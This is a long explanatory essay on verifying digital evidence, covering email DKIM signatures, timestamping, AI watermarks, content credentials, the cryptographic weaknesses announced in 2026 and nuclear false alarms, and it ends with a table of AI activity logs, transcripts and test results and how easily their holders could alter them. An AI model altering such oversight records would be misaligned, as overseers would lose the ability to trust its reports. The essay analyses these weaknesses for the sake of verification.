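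On 21 October, about two and a half weeks before the election, Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (2016) showed how to check the message's DKIM signature, which was valid. After security experts wrote in about signatures, PolitiFact updated its article on whether the emails were doctored. In March 2017 Brazile wrote that sending such messages to the campaign had been a mistake. The technical answer came within days of the denial, but the two sides did not agree until about five months later.

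One of DKIM's designers, Callas (2016), described its limits that same week in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*. The signature comes from whoever runs the mail system, not the individual sender, so a legitimate user might be able to send a message in a colleague's name and still get a valid signature. Someone who stole the system's key could sign and backdate anything, and Callas noted that such keys had long been kept on servers at the edge of the network. These weaknesses don't support the claim that WikiLeaks altered a stolen email, because WikiLeaks would have needed the mail system's key, and there was no evidence that it had one.

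### A picture of an email

In October 2020 the *New York Post* printed an email, supposedly from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. In it Vadym Pozharskyi, an adviser to a Ukrainian energy company, seemed to thank Hunter Biden for a meeting with his father. Pozharskyi had used Gmail, so an authentic message would carry Google's signature, but the newspaper published the email as a PDF, which does not include the signature. Errata Security (2020) pointed out that saving the raw message took no more skill than making the PDF. If the newspaper had published the raw message, anyone could have checked the signature.

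Robert Graham, who writes Errata Security, obtained the raw message and verified it by 29 October, five days before the election and about two weeks after the story appeared. The check takes minutes, and as in the earlier crises, most of the delay came from getting access to the data. According to The Washington Post's account, as quoted by Fox News, the paper had repeatedly asked Trump allies Rudy Giuliani and Stephen Bannon for a copy before the election, but they refused or ignored the requests.

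Lead Stories' *What 'DKIM' Verification Of Hunter Biden Email Proves* (2020) explains that the verification showed only that an account used by Pozharskyi had sent this text to an account used by Hunter Biden. It did not establish whether the text was true or what sort of meeting it referred to. Graham said that the meeting might have been a secret one or a handshake at a Washington social function.

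The Washington Post later obtained a copy of the laptop's drive and gave it to two security experts, who worked separately. The Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) reports that the experts verified nearly 22,000 of the nearly 129,000 emails. They found no clear evidence of tampering in the rest, but people had handled the drive so carelessly that some of the files needed to detect tampering were unusable. The signatures survived because each one depends only on its own message. Emptywheel notes that one of the most disputed emails, which Biden's critics read as referring to a share of a business deal for his father, could not be authenticated.

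An email without a valid signature may still be authentic. Bloomberg News (2025) used DKIM and other methods to check thousands of emails from an account of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and found no meaningful evidence of fakery. About 45% of the messages from 2013 to 2022 had a valid signature. The share rose from about 20% in 2013 to nearly two thirds in 2020 as more mail servers adopted DKIM. If those rates are typical of authentic email and forgeries never pass, a forged message from 2013 is only 1.25 times (1 / 0.8) as likely to fail the check as an authentic one. For 2020, the ratio is about 3. A failed check would not prove much alone in either year, but a valid signature would be very strong evidence that a message was authentic.

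Some cryptographers would like old email signatures to stop working as evidence. In a 2020 post on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University asked Google to replace its DKIM signing keys regularly and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge a signature on an old email, so a valid signature would no longer prove that the email was authentic, and thieves would have less reason to steal mail. Specter and colleagues designed a system that makes signatures forgeable automatically after a delay. Spam filters would still work, because they check a message's signature when it arrives.

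Their argument is reasonable, since most people whose email gets stolen are not politicians hiding something. But journalists would lose one of the few tests that can settle a dispute over a leak in an afternoon. The proposal also shows that a signature is good evidence only if it existed before outsiders could have had the key, so anyone relying on an old signature needs a way to prove its age.

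### Proving that a file existed by a certain date

A file's date proves little, because anyone can change a computer's clock. A better method is to publish the file's hash somewhere nobody can alter it later. According to Poynter (2026), people have printed hashes in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times* since at least 1995. The hash reveals nothing useful about the file, so the owner can keep a document secret for years and later show that it existed by the day the newspaper came out. A forger would have to replace copies of the paper in libraries around the world to backdate a document.

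One advertisement can cover any number of files. A timestamping service joins the files' hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until a single hash is left to publish. With about a million files, this takes 20 rounds. The owner of one file needs to keep only the 20 hashes that were paired with its branch, one from each round, and anyone can combine them with the file to recompute the published hash. Most services today sign the date and hash instead of buying an advertisement, which is faster but requires trusting the service's key.

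A published timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date. It doesn't show who made the file or whether its contents are true, and the file may be much older than the timestamp. A timestamp can also mislead someone who sees only one of many timestamped files. A fraudster could write a thousand memos predicting different outcomes of a summit, timestamp them all, and later reveal only the one that came true.

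To show that a file is not older than a certain date, its maker can include something nobody could have known earlier, such as a hash published that morning. Together, the two methods can narrow down when a signed file was made to within a few hours. But a signed photograph of a screen could still show an image from last year.

Timestamps help in a dispute mainly by limiting which events a forger can react to. If a ministry publishes a hash of its correspondence log every night, it can't add or remove a letter undetected after a scandal breaks. It could still have logged a false entry before then, but to make it useful, it would have had to foresee the scandal.

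### Watermarks

Unlike signatures and timestamps, which help authenticate genuine items, a watermark helps people recognise the output of a generator. SynthID, Google's watermarking system, makes small changes to an image that people can't see but Google's software can detect. Casey Newton relied on this kind of watermark when he checked the fake Uber Eats badge.

Google also has a version for text, which it described in *Nature* in 2024. In simplified form, the model draws two candidates for the next word instead of one. It uses a secret key and the preceding words to score each candidate 0 or 1, then writes the higher-scoring one. The scores look random to anyone without the key. The chosen word scores 1 three times in four if the candidates differ, and half the time if they are the same. If they differ in 80% of cases, the share of words that score 1 is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 70%,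 compared with 50% in text from any other source.

In 200 words, watermarked text will have about 140 ones and other text about 100. Unwatermarked text has less than a one in 100 million chance of reaching 140 by luck. A watermarked message of 20 words will have about 14 ones, which unwatermarked text reaches about 6% of the time. A watermark can therefore be nearly conclusive in a long report, but not in a message the length of a telegram. Rewriting or translating the text also replaces the words that carry the scores.

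A watermark shows that a particular company's generator made or altered at least part of an item, but not that the item is a forgery. A photographer might use an AI tool to sharpen a real picture, and a hostile government could run someone else's real picture through the same tool to make it seem forged. Investigators should look for an earlier copy before they dismiss a watermarked photograph.

Finding no watermark shows much less than finding one. Anyone can download an open model that adds none, or in many cases switch the watermark off, and Poynter notes that people can also remove invisible watermarks. A careless hoaxer may forget to take these steps, but an intelligence service preparing a forgery for a crisis almost certainly won't. A missing watermark therefore hardly changes the odds that an item is genuine in the cases that matter most.

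### Authentic files without credentials

Most authentic pictures carry no credentials. Poynter reported in February 2026 that Sony and Leica offered them on a limited number of camera models, and that few devices or social media platforms had fully integrated any credential standard. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign photographs by default, so the number of signed pictures is probably rising. But platforms often strip the credentials from uploaded pictures, and many email and messaging apps can't display them.

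Poynter argues that once credentials become normal, their absence will warn people to be sceptical. The strength of that warning depends on how common credentials are among authentic pictures from the same kind of source. Suppose forgers never get valid credentials. If 80% of authentic pictures from professional news photographers have them, a fake attributed to such a photographer is five times as likely to lack them as an authentic picture is (1 / 0.2). If only 1% of authentic pictures from a war zone have them, a fake is only 1.01 times as likely to lack them (1 / 0.99), so their absence is almost no evidence of forgery.

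Applying the photographers' ratio to everyone would be most unfair to witnesses with old phones, and would give the people they filmed a larger liar's dividend. Signing can also endanger witnesses, because a serial number in the credentials might identify a whistleblower's phone. ProofMode, a free app, lets people with ordinary phones sign what they record, but they have to install it beforehand. Someone who has filmed an unsigned video can still timestamp it within minutes. This wouldn't show that the video is authentic, but it would rule out later tampering and leave a forger very little time to have made it.

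A government can sign its announcements more easily than a witness can sign a video. If Qatar's news agency had signed every report with a key kept off its web server, the hackers could have posted the fake remarks attributed to the emir but not signed them. Foreign newsrooms could have noticed the missing signature within seconds. Its absence would not have persuaded Qatar's neighbours, who could have said that Qatar was withholding the signature because it regretted the remarks.

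### What the law requires

Laws on marking AI output began with the companies that make generators. The European Union's AI Act, which Gazis and colleagues discuss alongside the EU's rules on platforms and personal data, became law in 2024. Under the Act as passed, from 2 August 2026 providers of generators must mark their output in a form that software can detect, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers until February 2027 to add the marks for generators on the market before the August date. Whether an older generator has to comply yet depends on the final form of that change.

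A 2025 amendment delayed the start of California's AI Transparency Act from January 2026 to 2 August 2026. The act requires makers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put hidden information about origin in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool to detect it. The amendment also requires large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to show users whether a file carries information about its origin, and bars them from knowingly removing it. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 must give users the option to record such information when they take a picture.

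California's later duties on cameras and platforms will probably do more to help settle disputes in a crisis than the rules for generators. A forger working for a foreign government can ignore both laws and run an open model at home. But a journalist with an authentic photograph benefits if the camera signs it and the platform preserves the signature, although neither law can make a sceptical reader check the signature.

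### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

All these signatures depend on a mathematical problem being too hard for a forger to solve. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

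They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already supported the main point. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse would not say which algorithms it affected or whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

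Outsiders can't check this result the way they could check the origin of the seeds. The British agency learned of the result from its American partner through classified channels, so its confirmation is not an independent discovery. But the agency has skilled cryptographers and little reason to vouch for a result it doubted.

Nobody has said publicly whether the discovery affects signatures. The weak algorithms may only encrypt messages, in which case an attacker could read secrets but not sign a false photograph. If they do produce signatures, an attack might recover any private key, or only keys with some unusual property, and it might cost a hundred dollars or a hundred million. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive American networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. That list is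 weak evidence about the discovery, because those methods were already unapproved for government use.

The findings reportedly did not break RSA-2048, which many mail servers use to sign email with DKIM. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) attributes this to a Financial Times report citing two people familiar with the matter. The security of elliptic curves, which many content credentials use, is less certain. Bitcoin also depends on elliptic curves, and bloomingbit says there is no public evidence that the findings expose the private keys of Bitcoin wallets, but this is only mildly reassuring while the discoverers are keeping the evidence private.

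### Protecting old signatures

A broken signature method would affect old records as well as new ones. Suppose that in 2029 somebody publishes a practical way to work out a camera's private key from its public key. Anyone could then make a picture, date it 2025 and sign it with that key. The forgery would pass the same check as an authentic picture from 2025, so a valid signature would be little evidence of authenticity, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.

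Timestamps can prevent this if archivists add them early enough. An archive hashes the picture, its original signature and the camera's certificate together, then has the hash timestamped with a post-quantum signature or printed in a newspaper. In 2029 a checker can see that the camera's signature already existed in early 2027. If nobody could forge such signatures in early 2027, this one must be real. The archive can repeat the process whenever the latest method starts to look weak, and each new timestamp protects the older ones.

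Signing the old picture again with a post-quantum key does less, because the archive's own signature shows that the archive had the picture on that day but adds no evidence about the camera. The archive should therefore keep the original signature and timestamp it together with the picture. New cameras can use post-quantum signatures from the start. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American standards agency expects products to move to them.

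It is hard to know when forgery became possible. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the methods and exact dates of their discoveries, and they say the weaknesses have always existed, so a government might have found them years ago. If the discoveries do affect signatures, a timestamp from January 2027 would protect a record against anyone who learned the method later, but not against someone who already had it. This hardly matters for most photographs, because a government would be unlikely to risk revealing such a secret by forging a news picture, though it might take that risk to forge an order or treaty.

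The post-quantum methods are also fairly new. In July 2026 a Claude model working largely by itself for about 60 hours found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The attack cut the work needed to recover a key for the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, and the designers withdrew the scheme, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026). ML-DSA, an adopted signature standard, has held up better. Anthropic published a new quantum attack on it and a related standard on 30 November, but the attack poses no immediate threat, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

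An archive can reduce this risk by signing with two methods that depend on different mathematics, such as ML-DSA and a scheme built only from hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both. It can also print the hashes, since a printed hash doesn't depend on a private key. This takes little work, because one published hash can cover the whole collection, but the archive has to do it before forgers can use the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, while the British timetable sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. An archive that waits until 2030 to timestamp its old signatures may no longer be able to show which of them are authentic.

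## Authenticity in military and nuclear crises

An officer who sees a missile warning has minutes to respond, whereas an archive may have years to protect its old signatures. The deadline is so short partly because each side fears that the other will strike first. Thomas Schelling, the American economist and nuclear strategist, gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar simply left, but each may think the other is about to shoot and knows that the other may be thinking the same, so either could fire in what he regards as self-defence. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined whether two rational players could really multiply each other's fears in this way.

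Invented numbers show how the multiplication could work. Suppose each of two countries has a 5% chance of striking for its own reasons, plus half of whatever chance it thinks the other has of striking. If both estimate correctly, each has a chance p of striking, where

p = 5% + 0.5p

so p is 10%, twice the original figure. If fear counts for more and the 0.5 becomes 0.8, p rises to 25%.

Suppose, with the 0.5 restored, that a forged order persuades the first country that an attack is coming, and this adds 5 percentage points to its chance of striking for its own reasons. Its total chance of striking rises from 10% to about 17%. If the second country learns what the first believes, its chance rises too, to about 13%. This happens even if the second country knows the order is a forgery, because its opponent is now more frightened.

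Strategists call a crisis stable when neither side has reason to strike first. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020), in *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem*, explain that the traditional debate was about the gap between the payoffs of striking first and striking second. Missiles in fixed silos widen the gap, because a country that waits may lose them. Missiles that can survive an attack, such as those on hidden submarines, narrow it and give a government time to find out whether a report is authentic.

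### When to act on an unverified report

Let p be the probability that a report of an attack is genuine, and assume that a genuine report is also true. Let A be the loss from acting on a fake, and W the loss from ignoring a genuine report. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)A, and ignoring the report has an expected loss of pW. Acting is therefore better when

p > A / (A + W)

If acting on a fake would be four times as bad as ignoring a genuine report (A = 4, W = 1), the threshold for acting is 0.8. A leader who is 85% sure that the report is genuine should act. If learning how good deepfakes have become lowers her confidence to 70%, she should hold back.

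With the losses reversed (A = 1, W = 4), the threshold is 0.2, and the same fall from 85% to 70% doesn't change the decision. A weak fake can also be enough to justify acting. If the leader put the chance of an attack at 5% before seeing a video with a likelihood ratio of 5, the probability rises to about 21%, and she should act. With a threshold of 0.8, she would need evidence with a ratio of more than 76.

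Both losses depend on what "acting" means. Sending bomber crews to their aircraft does little harm if the warning is false, so a low threshold is reasonable. Launching missiles that nobody can recall could kill millions of people over a false warning. An opponent who sees bombers starting their engines may take precautions of its own, so even a minor precaution can do more harm than it seems to, and A should include that harm.

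A country that can still retaliate after an attack loses less by ignoring a genuine warning. The introduction to Schelling's December 1960 magazine article, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, calls for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". The concern then was that a meteor, an accident or deliberate mischief might set off a false alarm. Survivable forces protect against deepfakes in the same way, because a country that has them can wait for stronger evidence before launching.

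A leader can often wait for a check instead of deciding at once. If the check is always right, she should wait when the loss from the delay is smaller than the expected loss from the better immediate choice. That expected loss is the smaller of pW (for not acting) and (1 − p)A (for acting). With A = 1, W = 4 and a 50% chance that the report is genuine, acting is the better immediate choice, with an expected loss of 0.5, so she should wait if the loss from the delay is below 0.5.

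Real checks make mistakes. If this one is wrong one time in ten, following it has an expected loss of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.1 × 4 for genuine reports it rejects, plus 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 for fakes it accepts), so the loss from delay must be less than 0.25 for the check to be worthwhile. If the leader starts out 80% sure that the report is genuine, the same check is not worth any delay, because even after a verdict of "fake" the report would still have a 31% chance of being genuine and she would act anyway.

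### The false warning of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The data came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers, and had somehow entered the live warning display.

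According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the same warning appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not on board.

The false attack was very convincing because operators saw the pattern they would expect from an all-out attack, and its appearance at several command centres made a local fault seem unlikely (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). But all the screens showed data from NORAD's computers, so their agreement added almost no evidence that the attack was real. France's belief in the Niger papers likewise added almost no evidence that they were genuine.

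The satellites and radars were a better source because the test software did not control them, and they had detected no launches. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, the test data was on the system for three minutes, and NORAD was confident within eight minutes of the data appearing that no attack was under way.

Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, gave the best-known account of such a check in his memoirs. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone at three in the morning that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. He believed the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he heard in a third call that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

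The National Security Archive's account dates these calls to 9 November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to another false alarm, on 3 June 1980. Gates may have combined the two. He attributes the alarm to a military exercise on the computer, which was the cause in November. But his numbers fit June better, because the screens that night showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, and the alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

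Investigating the cause took much longer than establishing that the warning was false. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers had already reported that somebody loaded the wrong tape.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter on 14 November that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". His worry was reasonable, because if Soviet officers had seen American aircraft taking off, they would have had to guess why, and their own precautions might have looked to American officials like preparations for an attack. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, thought the American reply to Brezhnev was needlessly insulting.

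### Independent sensors and a slow all-clear

American warning officers could compare two kinds of sensor. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars track the missile itself. A flash of sunlight that causes a false alarm on a satellite will not usually cause one on a radar.

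The absence of a signal can be strong evidence that a warning is false. Suppose an officer thinks a warning has a 50% chance of being real, and the satellites would miss a real attack only 1% of the time. If the satellites detect nothing, the probability of an attack falls to about 1%. If the radars would also miss 1% of real attacks, for unrelated reasons, and they detect nothing either, it falls to about 0.01%. The radars can provide this evidence only after any missiles would have had time to come into view, which takes several minutes for missiles from Soviet territory.

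Officers also knew that most alarms were false. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Four of these led to a higher-level conference, with officers as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and none was an attack. Such a record gives people reason to doubt any new warning, but it can also make them careless. Shulman wrote that "complacency" about false alerts disturbed him.

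The false alarm of 3 June 1980 shows that an alert can continue after the warning has been contradicted. A faulty computer chip randomly inserted the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, then 200, and its duty officer ordered bomber crews to start their engines. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the timeline from declassified documents. NORAD reported no detections about three minutes after the alarm began, but the alert lasted 33 minutes.

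The numbers were suspicious because different command posts saw different attacks, and at one point the Pentagon's display apparently showed 220 missiles that had already landed. Hart and Goldwater concluded that everyone recognised the data as false within minutes. But the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher-level conference anyway, supposedly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off as part of the routine for such conferences.

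The Strategic Air Command then changed its duty officer's orders. They had required him to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Now, in most circumstances, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors. This took very little time because that data was already on another screen in the same room.

### Codes for orders, hotlines for messages

Sensors can show whether missiles are in the air, but an officer who receives a launch order also has to know whether it came from the president. The American system relies on codes rather than on recognising a voice. The president carries a card with secret codes and uses one to prove their identity to the Pentagon's command centre. The launch order then includes another code, which crews compare with one they hold in a locked safe. Many weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only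 when someone enters the right code.

A code can be far better evidence than a recording. A random code of eight letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possible values, so a forger with one guess has almost no chance, however good the cloned voice is. Checking the code takes seconds and, if both sides received the codes on paper in advance, doesn't depend on the kind of mathematics in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in 2026.

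But the codes establish only who gave the order. A president who believed a fake report could give an order with a valid code, and the crews would be right to accept it as authentic.

Hotlines help governments exchange messages. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when the two leaders' messages had taken hours to arrive. It carried text rather than speech, which gave translators time to get the words right. If a video appeared to show Russia's president announcing an attack, the White House could use the line to ask whether the video was real.

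Asking "Are you attacking us?" over a hotline is of little use, because an attacker would say no. A hotline is more useful when the reply contains something the other side can check, such as the route of an exercise or the number of missiles in a planned test. A hotline also establishes that a reassurance came from the other government, which a video on social media no longer does. Netanyahu had the same problem with the public when he tried to prove with a video that he was alive.

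A crisis telephone line helps only if both sides answer it. Dumbacher (2025) writes in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*) that Washington has no hotline with Beijing like the one it has with Moscow. The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but in February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

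### A general's false admission, May 2025

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025. India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May in retaliation for the killing of 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. A video that spread the next day seemed to show Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani armed forces' chief spokesman, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighters.

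Several Indian news organisations believed the clip was real. Alt News found that the television channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of it, and that the *Times of India*, *The Statesman* and the *Free Press Journal* reported the admission. The *Times of India* later rewrote its headline and story, and the others took theirs down.

The fact-checking site BOOM exposed the fake at 1:15 p.m. Indian time on 9 May, at most about a day and a half after it appeared. Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* describes how BOOM searched for frames from the clip and found a press conference from 27 December 2024. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who had been unsure about the Gabon video, analysed the new one. His software classified the voice as AI-generated, and the lips did not match the words.

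Alt News compared the audience in the two videos and found the same journalists in the same clothes and the same seats. This was the easiest evidence for readers to check, because the original was on the armed forces' YouTube channel. The detection tool Alt News used put the chance that the clip was AI-generated at 99% for the sound but only 3% for the pictures, since nearly all of the footage was real. A detector that looked only at the pictures would probably have judged the clip genuine.

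Neither fact-check reports that the video changed a military decision, and it would have been a poor way to deceive either high command. Pakistan's air force could count its own aircraft, and India's could use radar tracks and pilots' reports, rather than a Pakistani spokesman's statement, to judge what it had shot down. The two armies' heads of operations also had a hotline, and they agreed by telephone on 10 May to stop fighting.

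The clip had a better chance of influencing the public. Indian viewers who thought their side had won might have been readier to accept a ceasefire, or demanded that the government press its advantage. A forged admission that Pakistan had deliberately killed captured pilots would have been more dangerous, because it would have pushed opinion in only one direction and been much harder for the Indian government to check.

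### Planners and a fabricated news video

Late in 2025, NATO used deepfakes in an experiment on military planning. The experiment was part of a programme called the Innovation Continuum, which NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Applied Cognitive Effects Newsletter* (2026) describes in general terms as a way to develop and adopt new methods and technologies. The account of the result comes from Reality Defender, a company that made the deepfakes for the exercise and sells software for detecting them.

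Rauschenbach writes in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* that the participants were experienced planners at the operational level, which lies between national strategy and individual battles. They had detailed, verified reports showing no imminent threat from a fictional region, but they also had misleading AI tools and a fabricated news video. Under time pressure, they ordered military action against the region because of the video.

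The company considers this proof that even very skilled officers are vulnerable. But in its account it doesn't say how many people took part, and it matters whether forty planners decided separately or one team decided once. Nor does it mention a comparison group. If a second group had received the same reports without the video and still ordered action, the video would not have been the cause. A third group, given the false news in writing, could have shown whether video made any difference.

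An exercise also changes the losses in the decision rule. Nobody dies if planners attack an imaginary region, so A is close to zero and the threshold for acting is very low. Officers may also expect an exercise to give them something to attack. Commanders in a real crisis would face much larger losses and could ask for confirmation from their own aircraft or diplomats.

The result is still plausible, and NATO should repeat the test properly. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* concludes that planners are no better than other people at spotting deepfakes, but Reality Defender did not publish how many participants recognised the video as a deepfake. Some may have suspected it and acted anyway, in which case a detector would have helped less than the company suggests.

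### The case that fakes raise nuclear risk

Dumbacher argues that a deepfake would have to deceive very few people to be dangerous, because an American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. American and Russian forces can launch as soon as their sensors detect incoming missiles, which leaves a leader only minutes to judge the warning. Officials trying to verify it may look at foreign news and social media as well as secret sources. A deepfake seen at that moment could make a routine Russian missile test look like the start of a war.

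She adds that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. A fake could therefore reach a president before any intelligence analyst has looked at it.

Herbert Lin of Stanford University is more concerned with the volume of false material. His essay appeared in March 2026 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, quotes him as saying that AI could raise the risk by "overloading analysts" and "compressing decision timelines". In an excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Lin also writes that synthetic content often affects early assessments more than traditional intelligence does. His three scenarios, set in Taiwan, Korea and Europe, are hypothetical,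 so they cannot be evidence that this already happens.

Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr describe how public pressure can shorten the time leaders have to respond. In October 1962 the White House persuaded *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* to hold back their stories about Soviet missiles in Cuba until President Kennedy had spoken. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both reacted aggressively at first and became more cautious later. A leader today would probably not get those days without public pressure, and might face demands to respond before anyone had checked the facts.

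### Secret sources, slow publics and useful doubt

Much of this risk depends on leaders having no better evidence than the fake. The American government has satellites, radars and intercepted communications, and a deepfake of a Russian general would not make a satellite detect the heat of a missile launch. Dumbacher herself describes officials checking secret sources as well as public ones, and notes that American policy lets a president delay the decision until after a nuclear weapon has landed.

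This reassurance is weaker for countries with fewer sensors. North Korea has no comparable network of warning satellites, so a false report of an American attack might be among the best evidence its leader had. Its smaller forces are also easier to destroy, which raises W and lowers the threshold for acting. A fake is therefore probably most dangerous where leaders have the fewest independent ways to check it.

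Public pressure usually works too slowly to affect a decision made in minutes. It matters more in the days before, when leaders decide whether to put forces on alert, send ships or issue an ultimatum. That is enough time to expose many fakes, as BOOM did in May 2025. But the exposure has to come before the government commits itself, because a leader who has publicly promised retaliation may find it hard to back down when the evidence turns out to be fake.

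Doubt about evidence can also prevent rash action. If the threshold for a nuclear launch is very high, a leader who knows how easy it is to fake a recording should demand further evidence. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research centre, warns of the opposite danger, that disinformation may create just enough uncertainty to make caution look weak. Caution can look weak to a leader whose advisers think that failing to recognise a real attack would be far worse than launching one by mistake. A leader whose nuclear-armed submarines would survive an attack has much less reason to think so.

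Doubts about authenticity do harm when they lead a government to reject a true reassurance. A government that wants to calm a crisis might publish pictures of its bombers back in their hangars, and its opponent might dismiss them as AI-generated. This hardly matters if the opponent can see the hangars with its own satellites. Otherwise, a true and useful signal is lost, which is one more reason to send it over a hotline and let inspectors or attachés visit.

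### Which route has the best evidence

Dumbacher fears that a public fake could persuade a leader to act, and there is a precedent from before good deepfakes existed. In December 2016 a website published an invented threat by Israel's defence minister to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The story named an Israeli minister who had left office seven months earlier, and Israel's defence ministry quickly denied it. The fake provoked a public nuclear threat from a senior official, but Asif did no more than tweet. Dumbacher also cites widely seen deepfakes of Ukraine's president in 2022 and Russia's in 2023, and she reports no military response to either.

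There is better evidence that governments use false claims as pretexts, as Qatar's neighbours probably did in 2017. In October 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. CSIS's *Six Days in October* links the accusation to Russia's recent battlefield defeats. Hennigan (2022) reported that Russia offered no evidence and that Western leaders suspected it of preparing an excuse to escalate.

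Russia's foreign ministry posted a photograph of supposed bomb material, which Slovenia's government recognised as a 2010 picture of its own radioactive waste. Ukraine invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the sites Russia had named, and on 3 November the agency reported no sign of undeclared nuclear work. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but nobody outside its government knows whether it ever intended to. Exposing a pretext can deprive a government of others' support, even though its leaders already knew the truth.

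False data in a system that officers already trust is the best-documented route to a military reaction. In 1979 and 1980, such data caused aircraft to take off and bomber crews to board their planes, as declassified records show almost minute by minute. No one had forged the data, and the sensors exposed the error before anyone launched a weapon. These cases are therefore good evidence that false data can cause an alert, but only weak evidence that it could cause a war.

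AI inside the warning system could make this route more dangerous. The study of the June 1980 alarms considers what would have happened if officers had seen an AI system's assessment instead of a row of numbers. They could still have called NORAD, but NORAD might not have known how the system reached its conclusion. Dumbacher points out that such a system would have to learn from missile tests and invented data, because no nuclear missile attack has ever taken place. If the system estimated that an attack was 94% likely, to use the Irregular Warfare Center's example, that estimate would rest on simulations much like the one that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979. Officers could check it only if they still had the satellite and radar data on a separate screen, as the Strategic Air Command's duty officer did in 1980.

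## Evidence about advanced AI systems

In 1980 an officer could check a missile warning against satellite and radar data on another screen. People deciding whether an AI project should pause, accept restrictions or continue can rarely make a similar check. Most of their evidence is plain text, and the company or government that runs the project usually holds it.

| Record | Who usually holds it | How easily someone could alter it | Independent channel |
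|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs (commands a system ran, computers it contacted) | The AI company | Easily, for anyone who controls the server | Logs kept by the owners of the other computers |
| Model transcripts (everything an AI system wrote and did in one session) | The AI company | Very easily | Almost none, unless the system contacted outsiders |
| Test results | The company or a tester it invited | Easily, though choosing favourable test conditions is easier still | Someone else repeats the test on the same model |
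| Leaked documents | The leaker and the company | Easily, if the leaker has only a text copy | Other employees, signed emails, or the company's own admission |
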